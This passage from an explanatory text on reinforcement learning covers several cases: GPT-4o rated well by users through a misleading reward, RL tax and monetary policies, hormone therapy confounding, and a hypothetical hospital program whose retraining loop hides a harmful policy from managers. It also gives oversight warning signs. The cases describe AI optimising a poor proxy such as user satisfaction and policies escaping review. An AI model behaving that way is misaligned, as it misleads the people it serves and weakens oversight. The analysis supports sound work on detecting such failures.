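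In this case the developers put a bad policy into use, but confounding wasn't the cause. A trial that randomly assigns users to different versions measures the causal effect of the update on ratings, and the update probably did make users more satisfied with individual answers. The mistake was to treat satisfaction as a measure of whether the answers were good for users. A larger trial would have made the developers more certain of the effect on satisfaction without showing whether the answers were good for users.

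In the barometer example, the dog's reward was correct, but DQN misjudged which actions would increase it. GPT-4o had a different problem, because training did raise the reward, but the reward was a poor measure. A causal model of what makes users press the thumbs-up button wouldn't have helped unless somebody had also asked what those users needed. Schulte and Poupart's executability condition doesn't protect against this error either, since it concerns how accurately an agent can estimate its reward.

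### Taxes and interest rates in simulation

In economics, learned policies are still proposals. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (*The AI Economist*, 2020) trained simulated workers to gather materials, trade and build houses, while a simulated government learned to set income tax rates. The learned rates gave a 16 per cent better combination of equality and productivity than a leading tax formula from economics. Some of the workers also learned a familiar form of tax avoidance, alternating between high and low incomes to reduce their tax. However, they could only choose from the options the designers had included in the simulation.

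Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, estimated a model of the American economy from data for 1987 to 2007 and trained a program to set interest rates in it. When the model was a neural network, the program reduced a measure of how far inflation and output missed their targets by more than 43 per cent compared with actual policy. To calculate this, they assumed that the economy would respond to the new policy as it had to the old one, which the Lucas critique challenges.

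Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, argues that the field's successes depend on accurate simulators. Reinforcement learning researchers often control the process that generates their data, while economists mostly work with records of what happened. The International Monetary Fund working paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives similar reasons for the limited use of these methods in economics, including the difficulty of modelling the environment and choosing a suitable reward. No government has tried the proposed tax or interest-rate policies, so it is unknown whether they would perform worse than expected.

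### Hormone therapy before 2002

In medicine, a policy spread on the basis of misleading records, although no learning program was involved. In the 1990s, many doctors prescribed hormones to women after the menopause, partly in the hope of preventing heart disease. Grodstein and colleagues (2000) followed 70,533 American nurses for up to 20 years and found that those taking hormones had a 39 per cent lower risk of major heart disease, after adjusting for recorded differences. Around that time, about 15 million American women a year were taking hormones.

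The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women to take either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Its investigators stopped the trial early in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years. Heart disease was 29 per cent more common in the hormone group. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, the hormone group had seven more cases of heart disease, eight more strokes and eight more invasive breast cancers than the placebo group, but six fewer bowel cancers and five fewer hip fractures.

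Women who took hormones tended to be healthier and better off than those who didn't, which confounded the early studies. These studies also mostly compared current users with non-users, so they could miss women who had a heart attack soon after starting treatment. *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (Hernán and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed the nurses' records, counting from when each woman started treatment. Heart disease was 42 per cent more common among new users in the first two years, though the confidence interval included no effect. Over the whole period there was almost no difference. A better analysis of the same records could therefore have cast doubt on the supposed benefit before the trial did.

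The trial undermined the policy of giving hormones to older women to prevent heart disease. The policy had lasted for years because the harm was too small for doctors to notice in their own patients, and further studies of the same kind tended to repeat the same errors. Later research suggests that the risk to the heart is lower for women who start hormones soon after menopause, and doctors still prescribe them for its symptoms.

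### How a bad policy could escape notice

A learning program could make such a mistake harder to detect, because its policy changes the records it later learns from. At the hospital that doesn't record severity, for example, half of the patients are severely ill, and the program has learned to withhold a useful drug from everyone.

Suppose the hospital adopts the program as an adviser, and doctors override it for one in five severe patients. The hospital then retrains the program on its records, in which treated patients again did worse. Managers see the same pattern, conclude that overrides are harmful, and tell the doctors to follow the program's advice. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients at each stage.

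| Stage | Patients given the drug | Overall survival | Survival among treated patients | Survival among untreated patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 5,000 | 74.25% | 63.5% | 85.0% |
| Program advises, doctors sometimes override | 1,000 | 67.0% | 60.0% | 67.8% |
| Doctors always follow the program | 0 | 65.0% | No patients | 65.0% |

**The policy changes the records.** In the second stage, only severe patients receive the drug. The doctors' overrides save 200 lives by raising each treated patient's chance of survival from 40 to 60 per cent. But these severe patients still survive less often than patients whose doctors followed the program, so the overrides look harmful in the records.

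In the third stage, the new records contain no treated patients to compare with untreated ones. The drug's true effect therefore can't be estimated from these records, even if the hospital begins to record severity. Comparing one year with the next doesn't help once both years fall under the policy. If other hospitals buy the same program, they too will stop producing evidence about the drug.

When the program retrains on its own results, it learns that 65 per cent of untreated patients survive. Its estimate for the drug stays at 60 per cent because Q-learning doesn't update the value of an action that nobody takes. The program therefore still favours withholding the drug. Its forecast of 65 per cent now matches what happens, so a hospital that checks only the latest forecast against the latest results will find no error.

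The fall in survival from 74.25 to 67 per cent in the second stage ought to alarm managers, but they could blame it on sicker patients. Survival would have fallen just as far under the doctors' old practice if the share of severe cases had risen from 50 to about 72 per cent, and the hospital has no record of severity to rule this out. A policy that lowered survival by one point would be even easier to overlook.

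This sequence is hypothetical, but similar loops can arise in other systems. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) analyses programs that send police to districts where the programs predict crime. Officers find more crime where they patrol, and the program then sends them back. The paper proves that this can continue whatever the true crime rates are. It also gives a correction that puts less weight on incidents from districts that the program had chosen to patrol heavily. Eva avoided a similar loop at the Greek border by continuing to test types of traveller it had little data on.

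People may also have trouble following what a deployed system does. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that it may make too many small decisions for anyone to review and may keep changing its behaviour as it learns. In the hospital, a reviewer who approved the original policy might not notice that retraining had changed it.

### Warning signs

The earliest sign would be a gap between the forecast made before adoption and the results afterwards. The hospital's program predicted 85 per cent survival, and the actual figure would be far below that within weeks. The hospital has to keep the original forecast and compare later results with it, because each round of retraining replaces the forecast with one closer to the new results.

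Other signs would appear in the records. The number of patients receiving one treatment might fall towards zero, so the program's estimate for that treatment would depend on old data. Overrides might be concentrated among patients whom experienced doctors consider very ill. In that case, a higher death rate after overrides would be weak evidence that the overrides were mistakes, and the hospital should ask the doctors what they had noticed.

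When the reward measures the wrong thing, it rises while other measures stay flat or get worse. GPT-4o's user ratings looked good, but some expert testers were uneasy. A hospital that rewards a program for blood pressure should therefore also track deaths, kidney failure and length of stay, and keep at least one of these measures out of the reward.

The most reliable safeguard is to keep a comparison group. A hospital could pick some patients at random and have doctors treat them without the program's advice. In the example, 74.25 per cent of these patients would survive, compared with 65 per cent under the program. By the formula used earlier for trials, about 380 patients in each group would be enough to detect this difference. In a hospital with 10,000 such patients a year, the comparison group would be less than 4 per cent of them.

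A smaller harm would take longer to detect. To detect a fall of two percentage points from 74.25 per cent, the hospital would need about 7,700 patients in each group, or would have to pool its results with those of other hospitals. It would also need to keep the comparison group after the first successful test, because a policy that was safe at adoption can become harmful when the patients change or the program retrains.
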